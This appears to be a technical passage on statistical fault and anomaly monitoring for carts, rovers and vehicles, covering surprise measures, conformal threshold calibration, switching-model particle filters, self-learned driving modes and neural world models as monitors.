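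They propose measuring whether a system is still learning how its inputs determine its outputs. For the cart, the input x could be the commanded distance and the output y the measured movement. The mutual information between them is I(x; y) = H(y) − H(y | x), where H is entropy, the average Shannon surprise. It is the amount by which knowing the command reduces uncertainty about the movement. Mutual information surprise is the change in the estimate of I after m new observations are added to the first n.

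The estimate changes somewhat even when nothing is wrong, so they derive limits for it. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the change should lie within:

ln((n + m)/n) ± √(2m ln(2/ρ)) · ln(n + m)/(n + m)

The first term is the growth expected from a larger sample. The second allows for chance and is based on a proof that replacing one of N observations changes the estimate by at most 2 ln(N)/N. With 100 old observations, 20 new ones and ρ = 0.1, the limits are −0.25 and 0.62. The theorem assumes that the old observations are representative and greatly outnumber the new ones, and that there are many more possible inputs and outputs than observations.

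A result below the lower limit suggests that the inputs have become repetitive or the outputs noisier. A result above the upper limit suggests more varied inputs, less noise or a new kind of output. Wang and colleagues tested this on a simple system whose output was the last digit of its input. The measure stayed within its limits during ordinary exploration. It fell below them when the system observed the same point 100 times and when random digits replaced the outputs. It rose above them when the system explored very widely, when noise disappeared and when new output values appeared. All six results matched their predictions, while Shannon and Bayesian surprise showed no useful pattern.

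The comparison put the older measures at a disadvantage because they relied on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here assumed smooth functions, whereas the last digit drops from 9 to 0 at every multiple of ten. The test also broke one of the theorem's assumptions because it had only ten possible outputs, so Wang and colleagues had to adjust the first term of the limits.

In a larger simulation, ten mobile sensors mapped pollution while new sources kept appearing. When mutual information surprise crossed a limit, the system either changed where it sampled or split the old and new data into competing models. This reduced the average mapping error by 24% to 76%, depending on the sampling strategy. For a strategy based on Shannon surprise, the error fell from 6.64 to 1.60. Without mutual information surprise, taking 25 samples per time step instead of 10 reduced the error only to 6.23.

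These results show that the measure can help a system learn, but not that it can detect faults. A system counts as "well-regulated" if its mutual information stays constant. If a mechanic reverses the wires of the cart's motor, each command moves the cart in the wrong direction but determines its movement just as precisely. Mutual information is unchanged, so the cart still counts as well regulated. The test might react for a while, because its estimate mixes records from before and after the repair. The method also needs at least two new observations, so it cannot respond to a single alarming reading.

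### What a threshold means

A threshold on the Hellinger distance, which ranges from 0 to 1, means little unless we know how often normal operation exceeds it. A robot study in the next section uses a threshold of 0.5. For the cart, with prediction and sensor variances both 0.05, the distance reaches 0.5 at an innovation of 0.34 m, which a healthy cart exceeds on about 28% of steps. The cart's threshold would have to be 0.9 to limit false alarms to 1% of steps.

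Reusing one system's threshold on another isn't safe either. Kanapram and colleagues chose 0.4 for their vehicles, but the cart would exceed that on about 40% of healthy steps.

Even a better sensor can create a mismatch. Suppose engineers fit the cart with a sensor that has a tenth of the old error variance. The variance of the filter's prediction also falls, but only to about 0.029, far above the sensor's 0.005. Because the two distributions now have different widths, the Hellinger distance is 0.40 even when the reading matches the prediction exactly.

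### When faults are rare

When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose that a fault is present on 1 step in 100,000, and that a monitor detects 99% of faulty steps and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of healthy ones. In 10 million steps, it would catch 99 of the 100 faulty steps and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so about 1% of alarms would be real. At one reading per second, engineers would get about 87 alarms a day, of which fewer than one on average would be real.

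Perfect detection would barely change this, since it would add only one correct alarm. The false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about 0.001%, for half the alarms to be correct. Requiring two alarms in a row would make about 90% of alarms correct if faults lasted and false alarms were independent. But false alarms often occur in clusters, for instance while the cart crosses a wet patch of floor.

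### Setting the threshold from normal runs

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from normal runs that engineers have kept out of training. It works with any measure of mismatch and does not assume that errors are Gaussian:

1. Fit the model to some of the normal runs and set n others aside.
2. Give each of the n runs a score, such as its highest NIS.
3. Score a new run in the same way, and count how many of the n runs scored at least as high. If the count is c, the p-value is (c + 1)/(n + 1).
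4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is no higher than α, the false-alarm rate that the engineers will accept.

If the new run is normal, it is of the same kind as the n held-out runs, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most α. With 19 held-out runs, a normal run has a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 runs and an α of 5%, so its threshold is the highest of the 19 scores. With 18 runs, the lowest possible p-value would be 5.3%, and the monitor could never raise an alarm. A monitor can raise the alarm during a run, as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

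The "+1" matters when there are few runs. Without it, the threshold for 20 runs would be the second-highest score, which 95% of the runs do not exceed. A new normal run exceeds that score with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, almost double the intended 5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a system for detecting robot failures, omits the correction and treats its error level as approximate.

Some systems use one threshold for the whole run, as in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). But a robot's scores can vary a lot between the start and end of a task. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) use some of the held-out runs to find the average score at each moment and the rest to decide how far above that average to set the threshold. Their monitor has one score for unfamiliar observations and another for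 uncertainty about what to do next, and it raises an alarm only when both are too high. Requiring both cannot raise the false-alarm rate above that of either score alone, so the bound for either score still applies.

The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of held-out runs that the engineers might have collected. With 19 runs and an α of 5%, the threshold they actually get has about a 14% chance of a false-alarm rate above 10%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) offers a stronger guarantee for a particular set of held-out runs, but its method detects fewer anomalies. Neither guarantee covers missed faults. A monitor that gave every run a random score would have the promised false-alarm rate, but it would flag faulty runs no more often than normal ones.

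Conformal calibration also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the scores are equally probable in any order. Successive readings from one run rarely satisfy this, because each depends on the ones before. Whole runs come closer, unless the cart's wheels wear down from one run to the next. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in the environment or in operators' behaviour can invalidate the guarantee after deployment.

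*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha et al., 2026) gives a bound on how much the guarantee weakens. The bound depends on the largest change in any event's probability when the new score is swapped with an old one. If this change averages 0.02 over all the old scores, a 5% limit becomes roughly a 7% limit. In practice, nobody knows this average exactly. The paper's method gives more weight to past errors from conditions like the current ones, but this leaves less data to calibrate with. For example, if each score counts 1% less with each step, even an endless history is worth only about 100 scores. The lowest possible p-value is then about 1%, far too high for the monitor with rare faults.

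Engineers may care more about the share of alarms that are false than about the share of normal runs that trigger them. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, control the share of false alarms with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts a batch of m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is at most kα/m, and flags the first k. In a demonstration on Space Shuttle data with α at 20%, 18% of the flagged observations were false alarms and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies. Detecting very rare faults takes much more calibration data. Flagging a single fault among 10,000 readings at the same α requires a p-value of at most 0.00002, and therefore at least 49,999 held-out scores. A monitor also can't wait for a full batch, and versions of the procedure that decide immediately are more cautious about flagging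 anomalies.

### Can a model be tested on its own?

A conformal threshold identifies runs that are unusual under the model of normal operation, but it doesn't compare that model with any other explanation. Statisticians disagree about whether an unusual result is enough on its own to count against a model.

George Box argued that Bayesian estimation needs a separate check on the model. *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980) divides a statistical model into the updated belief, used for estimation, and the predictive distribution, used for criticism. Bayes' rule produces an updated belief however badly the model fits, and a poor fit shows only in the size of the rule's denominator, p(yₜ | past). In *Ecumenism in Statistics* (1982), Box concluded that Bayes' rule "completely solves the problem of estimation" but cannot supply the most essential part of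 criticism, which requires comparing the data with what the model would usually produce. The NIS test is a predictive check of this kind.

The best argument for predictive checks is that nobody can list every alternative. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) gives the example of Newtonian physics, which the orbit of Mercury and other anomalies had shown to be wrong in some way by the early twentieth century, before relativity and quantum mechanics existed. For a monitor, an incomplete list can be worse than none. Suppose the cart's monitor only compares a healthy cart with one whose wheels slip, and the position sensor suddenly reads 3 m too high. Slipping makes readings too low, so this reading is about 500 times as probable from a healthy cart as from a slipping one. The comparison therefore raises the monitor's estimate of the probability that the cart is healthy,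 even though NIS reaches 90.

The best argument for Bayes factors is that an improbable reading counts against a model only if something else would explain it better. Every throw at the dartboard is improbable, but none suggests a fault. The same problem can arise with a long record of readings. Suppose 10,000 innovations average 6.2 mm. A healthy cart would produce an average at least that far from zero about 5% of the time, so a test at the 5% level would reject the model of normal. But suppose the alternative is a cart that overshoots or undershoots every step by the same amount, up to half a metre. Its average innovation would settle between −1 m and +1 m. If every value in that range is equally likely, an average of 6.2 mm is about 37 times as probable from a healthy cart as from a faulty one. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* favours predictive checks but accepts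 that p-values can greatly overstate the evidence. It also quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who held that tests without an alternative have no place in Bayesian statistics and that anyone who takes other models seriously should include them in the comparison.

That advice leaves the designer to decide how probable each reading would be under the alternative, and the answer can depend on details that hardly affect the tracking. If the track were 200 m long instead of 20 m, a cart that someone had moved could be anywhere on it, and the Bayes factor surprise of the 12.0 m reading would fall from 5.9 to 0.59, turning evidence for a move into weak evidence against one. This is reasonable if the track really is longer, but designers often have no such fact to rely on. If the possible positions had no limit, neither the density nor the Bayes factor would be defined, a difficulty that *50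 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022) also raises.

Some statisticians criticize predictive checks for using the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it, which makes a poor fit harder to detect. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) describes a version that leaves out each observation while predicting it. A Kalman filter similarly predicts each reading before it arrives.

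A more serious problem for monitors is that, with enough data, a test will reject any imperfect model. If the cart's true innovation variance is 1% higher than the filter assumes, the difference is harmless, but a windowed NIS test set to a 1% false-alarm rate would raise an alarm about half the time with a 30-hour window. *Comment* (2008), a reply in a debate about such checks, assumes the model is wrong and uses them to explore how. An analyst can work that way, but a monitor has to decide whether to raise an alarm.

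It seems best for a monitor to run a predictive check first and then compare specific explanations. The check can raise the alarm without a list of faults, but *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failed check gives little guidance on what model to use instead. Comparing explanations can then help the system or its engineers decide what to do.

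When the alternative makes every reading equally probable, as for the cart that someone may have moved, the two methods rank readings in the same order and differ only in the threshold. A predictive check with a 0.1% false-alarm rate raises an alarm at an innovation of 1.04 m. If someone moves the cart on 1 step in 10,000, a move becomes the more probable explanation only at 1.58 m, which a healthy cart exceeds about once in 1.6 million steps. If missing a move is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold falls to 1.25 m.

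## How can a system learn several kinds of normal behaviour from its own experience?

So far, the cart has always moved the distance set by the last command, give or take a small error. A monitor cannot use this rule if it does not receive the commands, for instance when a person is driving. It then has to infer from the readings whether the vehicle is driving straight, turning or stopping. Each of these has its own rule of motion, so a single rule that averages them would not describe any of them.

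Suppose the cart travels 1 m per step on 80% of steps and stands at a loading point on the other 20%, with the same movement error as before (a variance of 0.025). Its average movement is 0.8 m per step. The variance around that average is 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² + 0.025 = 0.185, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43 m. Under a single Gaussian rule with these values, a movement of 0.5 m is 0.7 standard deviations from the average, and standing still is 1.9 standard deviations away. A cart moving at half speed would therefore look more normal than one that has stopped to load.

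### Switching models

A switching model gives each kind of behaviour a mode with its own rule of motion, and adds the probabilities of moving from one mode to another. If zₜ is the mode at time t, the cart's model has three parts:

P(zₜ | zₜ₋₁)

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + u(zₜ) + wₜ

yₜ = xₜ + vₜ

Here u is 1 m when the cart is travelling and 0 when it is standing. Suppose a travelling cart stops with probability 0.05 at each step and a standing cart sets off with probability 0.2. These probabilities produce the 80:20 split between travelling and standing.

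No sensor reports the mode, so an exact calculation would need a separate Kalman filter for every possible sequence of modes. With two modes, there are more than a million sequences after 20 steps. A particle filter keeps a manageable number of samples, or particles, instead. In a Markov jump particle filter, each particle holds one mode and one Kalman filter estimate. At each step, the filter does the following:

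1. Draw a new mode for every particle, using the transition probabilities.
2. Run the Kalman prediction step for each particle, using its mode's rule of motion.
3. When the reading arrives, weight each particle by the probability density that it gave to the reading, and update its estimate.
4. Draw a new set of particles from the old one, with chances proportional to the weights. Particles that predicted well tend to leave several copies, and the others tend to disappear.

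Suppose 1,000 particles are all travelling, each with an estimate of 10.0 m and a variance of 0.025. About 50 switch to standing and predict a reading of 10.0 m, while the rest predict 11.0 m. If the reading is 10.1 m, each standing particle gets a weight of 1.20 and each travelling one gets 0.022. The 50 standing particles then have 74% of the total weight, so about 740 of the next 1,000 particles will be standing. A second reading of 10.1 m raises their share to more than 99%.

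A cart at half speed now fits neither mode. If a particle stays in the travelling mode, its innovations settle around −1 m. A particle that switches modes on every step would fit the readings better, but it would need one stop and one start every two steps, and each such pair has a probability of only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01.

The particles' mismatches still have to be combined into one score. *Learning Multi-Modal Self-Awareness Models for Autonomous Vehicles from Human Driving* (Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun and colleagues, 2018) uses the median size of the particles' innovations. When the cart stops, the median particle is still moving, so the score jumps to 0.9 m for one step even though the stop is normal. A monitor that uses the median should probably wait for a second high score before raising an alarm.

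The interacting multiple model filter, another way to track a switching system, runs a Kalman filter for each mode and blends the results, usually with transition probabilities that the designer has fixed. Kanapram and colleagues preferred the particle version partly because its transition probabilities can change with time. If a stationary cart has a fixed 20% probability of setting off at each step, it has an 80% probability of staying still for another step, however long it has already stood. A monitor that scores each step separately would therefore never flag a cart that had broken down at a loading point. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues let the probabilities depend on how long the vehicle has been in its current mode, so an overlong stop becomes improbable.

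### Modes that engineers name in advance

In the earliest use of these filters to monitor robots, engineers listed the modes in advance, including faults. *Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers* (Dearden, Willeke et al., 2004) describes a NASA project to detect faults on board a Mars rover. A rover's motor may be idle or powered, or it may have a faulty encoder (the sensor that measures its rotation). Each mode has its own equations relating quantities such as the motor's speed and current. The share of particles in a mode estimates the probability that the motor is in that mode.

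An earlier NASA system, Livingstone, flew on the Deep Space One spacecraft in 1999. It handled only discrete modes, so separate monitors translated the sensor readings into discrete values. Because these monitors typically waited for readings to settle, such systems generally could not diagnose brief events. A particle filter works on the readings directly and can keep several explanations at once. For example, if nobody knows exactly when a rover began to carry out a command to accelerate, its speed could have any of several values. Dearden and colleagues point out that an action suited to the most probable state may be catastrophic in another possible state.

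Normal operation here means that the rover is probably in one of its healthy modes. With this definition, an alarm can identify the likely fault, which a high NIS cannot do. However, the filter will attribute an unlisted fault to whichever listed mode fits best, even if the fit is poor.

The filter can also miss listed faults, because they are rare. Suppose the cart's filter has 1,000 particles and the sensor breaks on one step in 10,000. When the sensor breaks, there is a 90% chance that no particle moves to the "broken sensor" mode on that step. The filter then assigns the fault zero probability, however well it would explain the reading. The filter would need about 30,000 particles for a 95% chance of having at least one in the right mode. A particle that reaches that mode may still be lost, since a single particle of average weight has a 37% chance of leaving no copy when the filter draws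 the next set.

If the fault persists, particles have more chances to enter the fault mode, but they may do so too late. Suppose the sensor starts to read 3 m too high. The healthy particles' estimates shift towards the false readings, halving the innovation at each step, so after about five steps the innovations look normal again. There is a 61% chance that none of the 1,000 particles has entered the fault mode by then, and after that the readings fit the fault mode no better than the healthy one.

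A rover has little computing power to spare for extra particles, so *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, by Thrun, Langford and Verma, describes a filter that keeps more of its particles in states that would be dangerous to overlook. The filter distributes particles in proportion to r(z) · p(z, x | readings), where r is the risk attached to a mode. It multiplies a particle's usual weight by the risk of its new mode divided by the risk of its old one. Suppose a broken sensor has a risk of 1,000 and a working one has a risk of 1. If one particle in 1,000 enters the fault mode, and both modes explain the reading equally well, that particle gets about half of the copies in the next set. Dividing by the risk afterwards recovers the actual probabilities.

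In Dearden and colleagues' version, the filter still draws each new mode with its ordinary probability, so the method does more to preserve particles that have reached a fault mode than to help particles reach one. Thrun and colleagues calculate the risks with a planning method that estimates the value of tracking each state, while Dearden and colleagues set them by rules of thumb in their experiments.

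Other remedies use particles more efficiently. Dearden and colleagues describe a filter that groups similar states and examines them separately only when there is enough evidence for the group. For a six-wheeled rover, one mode for "a wheel motor has failed" could replace six separate ones and would be six times as probable as any of them. They also describe filters in which each particle carries a whole Gaussian distribution, as in the Markov jump particle filter, so the particles only have to cover the modes. The method in *Scalable robot fault detection and identification* (Verma and Simmons, 2006) concentrates computation on the states most relevant at the time while still tracking the rest. In a simulation of a six-wheeled rover, it performed significantly better than a classical particle filter.

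When there are only a few modes, the filter can calculate how well each one explains the new reading for every particle before it draws any modes. With this method, nearly every particle would move to the fault mode at once after a reading as extreme as the earlier 13.0 m.

### Modes that come from the system's own errors

Engineers could hardly list every manoeuvre of a car the way they can list the modes of a motor. *Multi-sensorial generative and descriptive self-awareness models for autonomous systems* (Regazzoni, Marcenaro and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a vehicle find its modes in recordings of its own behaviour. Its idea of an autobiographical memory comes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. The paper compares this memory to a book in which each page holds a switching model of one kind of experience. The vehicle adds a page when no existing model fits its experience.

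The framework describes the vehicle by a generalized state, which contains a quantity and its rates of change:

X̃ = [X, X′, X″, …]

In the experiments it stops at the first rate of change, so for a moving vehicle it contains position and velocity. A model m predicts the next generalized state from the present one:

X̃ₜ₊₁ = X̃ₜ + fₘ(X̃ₜ) + wₜ

The function fₘ is the change that the model expects, and wₜ is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The error εₜ is the difference between what the vehicle observes and what the model predicted. Operation is normal if these errors look like the noise, and the abnormality score is a distance between the two distributions:

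θₜ = Δ(p(w), p(εₜ | X̃ₜ))

Like the tests on a Kalman filter's innovations, this checks the mean and variance of the errors, but not whether successive errors are correlated.

The first model expects no change at all, so f₀ = 0. It is right about a parked vehicle and wrong about a moving one, but its errors are useful. If the cart moves 1 m in a step, the error is about 1 m, so a record of the errors is also a record of how the cart moved at each place. The next model comes from that record:

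1. Run the first model on a recording of normal operation and store each state with its error.
2. Group the records into regions in which the errors are nearly constant.
3. Give each region its own rule of motion by adding the region's average error to the old prediction.
4. Count how often the vehicle goes from each region to each other one, which gives the transition probabilities.

The regions now serve as the modes of a switching model, and a Markov jump particle filter can track them.

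Suppose the cart always moves 1 m per step over the first 13 m of track and 0.5 m per step over the last 2 m before its loading point. The first model's errors form two groups, around 1 m and around 0.5 m, and each group becomes a region. If the method put all 17 steps in one region, the average error would be 0.88 m. The new rule would predict 0.12 m too little on the fast stretch and 0.38 m too much on the slow one, so the remaining errors would not look like noise.

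Very small regions would avoid this problem, but they would fit the recording's accidents as well as its patterns. Regazzoni and colleagues therefore choose the regions that minimize:

Σₛ [Σ(εₛ) + β Σ(Xₛ)⁻¹]

The outer sum runs over the regions s, and the Σ( ) inside it is a covariance. The first term is small when a region's errors are alike, and the second is small when the region is large. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. In practice, the group used standard clustering algorithms. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used one that gave velocity more weight than position, so that places where the vehicle moved in the same way were more likely to share a region.

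When the vehicle has a new experience, it runs all its models in parallel and selects the one with the smallest errors. If those errors are still too large, it stores them and repeats the clustering to create a new model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set the error limit at the average distance between neighbouring regions plus three standard deviations of those distances. Because this limit is based on the spacing of the regions and has no direct connection to the size of errors in normal driving, it does not imply any particular false-alarm rate.

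Camera images need a different starting point because the whole picture changes even in ordinary driving. Regazzoni and colleagues first train a neural network on images of straight driving, then train the next network on the images of curves where the first one fails.

### What the vehicle experiments showed

Regazzoni and colleagues illustrated the framework with a small vehicle that drove a reference circuit inside a walled area. In a second run, it had to steer around stationary obstacles. One set of models used the steering angle, motor power and rotor speed, and another used the camera. The abnormality score for the internal sensors was the Hellinger distance between prediction and evidence. They set the alarm threshold at 0.5 because it is the midpoint of the 0-to-1 scale.

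On the reference circuit, the first model's predictions were constantly wrong because it predicts that a moving vehicle will stay still. The researchers then ran the learned model on both the circuit and the obstacle run, and concluded that it detected the abnormal behaviour. However, they presented example plots of the score without any detection or false-alarm rates. The plot for normal driving came from the recording used to train the model, so it is weak evidence about false alarms on a new lap. A threshold of 0.5 was far too low for the healthy cart.

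A simulation in the same article combined two models. One agent approached another that was moving in a straight line, and the model learned how their motions depended on each other. When an obstacle forced the first agent to change course, the abnormality scores were high at first and fell after about 11 steps, once the agent had passed it.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report detection results. A person drove their vehicle around a building, and the system divided the recorded positions and velocities into 115 regions. In one test, the vehicle made a U-turn after meeting a pedestrian, and in another it stopped to let pedestrians cross. The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), for which guessing would give 50%. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal moment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one.

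| Particles | Time per position reading | AUC, U-turn | AUC, emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.6 ms | 91.0% | 85.1% |
| 25 | 33.4 ms | 94.1% | 93.0% |
| 50 | 65.4 ms | 96.2% | 96.1% |

Fifty particles do not need to cover all 115 regions at once, because a vehicle in one region can reach only a few others on the next step. The position model was fast enough to use while driving, with a new reading every 110 ms. The camera model was too slow to keep up, taking about 190 ms per image when a new one arrived every 50 ms.

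The U-turn also shows how specific the learned rules were. Afterwards the vehicle's innovations were high on the way back because it had driven that road only in the other direction. The position model's regions were tied to particular places, so a detour learned at one corner of the building could still be abnormal at the next. The camera model used only seven regions, which recurred on different straights and curves.

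In *Collective awareness for abnormality detection in connected autonomous vehicles*, Kanapram, Patrone and colleagues (2020) used recordings of two vehicles driving in convoy. Their method found 35 groups of states and 35 groups of rates of change. They kept 442 of the 1,225 possible pairs as modes. When the leading vehicle made an emergency stop, its model had an AUC of 0.904 and classified 98.3% of moments correctly. These results come from one manoeuvre on a familiar circuit. The recording had only about 3,200 time steps, or about seven per mode, which is very little data for estimating a 442 × 442 table of transition probabilities.

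The follower ran its own copy of the leader's model, using data sent by radio. When a simulation of poor reception dropped 3.1% of the data packets, the AUC fell to 0.706, but accuracy fell only to 97.6%. Accuracy probably changed so little because few moments were abnormal. Even a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify most moments correctly, so the AUC is the better guide here.

The choice of sensors also affected which events a model detected. Kanapram and colleagues tested a single vehicle that steered around a standing pedestrian. The model that paired steering with speed detected this manoeuvre, although it had missed the convoy's emergency stop. The model that paired speed with motor power missed the manoeuvre because neither quantity changed much. The model that paired steering with power detected both events.

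They set the threshold at 0.3 in these tests, compared with 0.4 in the radio study and 0.5 in the original case study. They derived 0.3 by assuming that a situation is normal if at least half of the evidence falls within the region that contains 60% of the predicted distribution. This rule is more explicit than taking the middle of the scale, but it also leaves the false-alarm rate unknown.

Kanapram and colleagues also tried to detect unusual combinations of positions that were normal individually. When a pedestrian stopped only the following vehicle, the leader's own models detected no anomaly. They had recorded how often each region of the leader's route coincided with each region of the follower's, and they used one minus that probability as a joint score. The score rose while the pedestrian was in the way, but it would need careful calibration. If the follower is equally likely to be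 in any of three regions when the leader is in a given place, all three are normal, yet each gets a score of 0.67.

### When learning makes a fault normal

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues define an abnormality as behaviour that the system has not seen before. The first time a vehicle steers around an obstacle, the manoeuvre therefore counts as abnormal, even though it is the right thing to do. Once the vehicle has clustered the errors and added a model of the manoeuvre, a similar detour produces only small errors and counts as normal, which is what an engineer would want for harmless new behaviour.

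The same procedure would work on the cart's slipping wheels. Suppose the cart covers 0.9 m per step instead of 1 m. The old model's predictions are consistently 0.1 m too long, so clustering produces a new rule with a movement of 0.9 m. A hundred steps are enough to estimate the new movement to within about 2 cm, which takes less than two minutes at one reading per second. The errors under the new rule have a mean of zero, so the slipping cart counts as normal.

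The definition does not distinguish the two cases. Subtracting a region's average error leaves errors with an average of zero, whatever caused them. The system would fail to learn a fault only if the fault's errors had no stable pattern, or if the fault made the errors more variable and the designer had fixed the permitted noise in advance. The system would learn gradual wear as a series of new models, each a little further from the original.

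Adding models to the memory also makes alarms less likely in general. The vehicle measures each experience's error against the model that fits it best, so an extra model can never raise that error. If the alarm threshold is fixed, learning can therefore remove alarms but not add them. Some of the removed alarms will be false, but a model learned from a fault removes true alarms.

None of these vehicle experiments included a faulty component, so they do not show how often this would happen. In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' experiments, the system learned offline, which lets people inspect a recording before it becomes part of the model. Regazzoni and colleagues leave fully unsupervised learning to future work. They state that their article does not address safety and that someone would need to assess the learned models against safety and security standards.

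In their account of Damasio's theory, fear can arise when an experience matches nothing in memory or when it matches the memory of a dangerous episode. A vehicle could likewise keep a model of slipping wheels without treating it as a model of normal operation, which would begin to solve the problem. Each new model would need to be labelled normal or abnormal using something other than how well the model fits the data, such as an inspection of the wheels or a check that the vehicle still stops where it should.

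With that label, the learned model becomes a named fault mode like those of the rovers. The model also makes the next occurrence of the fault easier to detect, for the same reason that the CUSUM test detects a slip of known size much sooner than a single-step NIS test does.

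## What changes when a neural network learns the dynamics?

A switching model combines simple rules of motion, such as "move 1 m per step", but no short list of such rules describes a swinging crane load or a walking robot. Camera images are also too large for the Kalman filter's equations. Even a 64-by-64-pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, so its innovation covariance S would have about 75 million distinct entries. A world model, a neural network that learns to predict future states or observations from past ones and from actions, can handle both complex motion and camera images. However, engineers lose the chi-square distribution, which they used to determine how large a mismatch to expect from a healthy system.

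### The recurrent state-space model

Many world models use a design from Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, called the recurrent state-space model. It divides the hidden state into a memory hₜ, which the network calculates exactly from the past, and a random part sₜ, about which it has only a belief:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

p(sₜ | hₜ)

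q(sₜ | hₜ, yₜ)

p(yₜ | hₜ, sₜ)

Hafner and colleagues compare the model to a non-linear Kalman filter, and the steps correspond closely. The function f is a recurrent neural network that updates the memory after each action. The network p(sₜ | hₜ) takes the memory and outputs a mean and a variance, which replace the filter's m⁻ and P⁻. When the reading arrives, the encoder q outputs a new mean and variance, so it replaces the Kalman gain. The decoder p(yₜ | hₜ, sₜ) predicts the reading from the hidden state, as H did in the filter.

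The memory and the random part of the hidden state are both useful. If the cart reaches a junction where it may go left or right, a model with only a memory has to make one prediction, and the safest guess is a blurred cart between the two tracks. Adding a random part lets the model predict either route. But a model with only a random part draws a new sample at every step, which makes it hard to preserve a fact such as which load the cart picked up 50 steps ago. In the experiments, planning worked well only when the model had both parts.

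### What training minimizes

Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce this loss over the recordings:

loss = −ln p(yₜ | hₜ, sₜ) + D(q(sₜ | hₜ, yₜ) ‖ p(sₜ | hₜ))

The logarithm, averaged over samples of sₜ from the encoder, is small when the decoder can reconstruct the reading. The divergence D is Bayesian surprise with the new belief as the first argument, and it is small when that belief stays close to what the model predicted before the reading.

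The loss is never less than the Shannon surprise of the reading, and the two are equal if the encoder follows Bayes' rule exactly. The cart's Kalman filter does, so the Shannon surprise of the 12.0 m reading, 4.8, equals the sum of 2.2 for reconstruction and 2.6 for Bayesian surprise. A neural encoder only approximates Bayes' rule, so its loss overstates the surprise by an amount that is usually impossible to calculate.

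An encoder can also reduce Bayesian surprise by discarding whatever is hard to predict. At the extreme, the hidden state never changes, so the model predicts it perfectly and Bayesian surprise is always zero. DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*) guards against this by ignoring any Bayesian surprise below 1 during training. This works well for an agent that is learning to act but is less suitable for a monitor. A healthy cart's Bayesian surprise averages only 0.35 under the Kalman filter, so a network trained this way could stop improving its dynamics model well before it predicted as accurately as the filter.

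### What the network no longer guarantees

In a Kalman filter, an engineer can identify which number represents position and read its variance in square metres, but a learned hidden state has no such labels. If the network stored the cart's position doubled and with its sign reversed, and the decoder undid the change, the loss would be the same. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that the learned state is a summary of the past that need not equal the physical state, and that its contents may not be visible. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in something that matters for safety, such as a worn brake.

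The predicted variance is also harder to trust. *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues, 2024) lists reliable uncertainty among the strengths of Kalman filters with accurate models, but notes that it is hard to get from neural networks, partly because there is typically no true value of the uncertainty to learn from. *Bayesian KalmanNet* (2023) finds that when networks replace parts of a Kalman filter, engineers can reliably extract the error covariance only in some settings, such as when the state has fewer variables than the observation.

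Training can even drive the predicted variance towards zero. A network that predicts a mean μ and a variance σ² usually minimizes ½[ln σ² + (y − μ)²/σ²], which is lowest when σ² equals the squared error. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) explains that when a large network memorizes its training data, including the noise, its errors shrink towards zero and so do its predicted variances. Suppose a network predicts its recordings of the cart to within 1 cm and so learns a standard deviation of 1 cm. On a new run, healthy innovations still have a standard deviation of about 32 cm, so NIS averages about 1,000 instead of 1. The paper proposes fitting the variance on data that the network did not use to learn the mean.

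Some models do not learn the variance of their readings. The original recurrent state-space model fixed it at 1 for every pixel, which reduces the reconstruction term to a squared error. An error in the pixels that show a loose wheel then counts the same as an equally large error in the pixels that show the wall behind it.

A network can predict a complicated machine's behavior better than a filter with the wrong equations. But engineers have to measure the normal range of the network's errors, for instance by conformal calibration, because no theorem gives that range.

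### World models as monitors

The simplest monitor of this kind is for a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error to collect rewards. A Dreamer agent does most of this learning inside its world model, which engineers usually discard after training. Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, keep the model running. At every step it predicts the next 16 steps, and once those have passed, the monitor averages the absolute differences between the predictions and what happened. Because the model and the agent learned from the same experience, the researchers assume that the agent has not learned to handle situations the model predicts badly.

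In their simulations, the error rose when gravity increased by 50% and a walking figure fell to its knees. It also rose when they hit a real 600-gram quadcopter with a broomstick. These were example runs without detection rates. In another simulated run, a healthy robot arm's error reached about 1.5 while it fetched a ball, then dropped to about 0.4 while it held the ball in place. When the researchers tripled the gear ratio of the arm's elbow, the error rose to about 1.0. A fixed threshold low enough to detect this fault would also have flagged the normal fetching motion. NIS would allow for this if the model assigned more uncertainty to its predictions during fetching.

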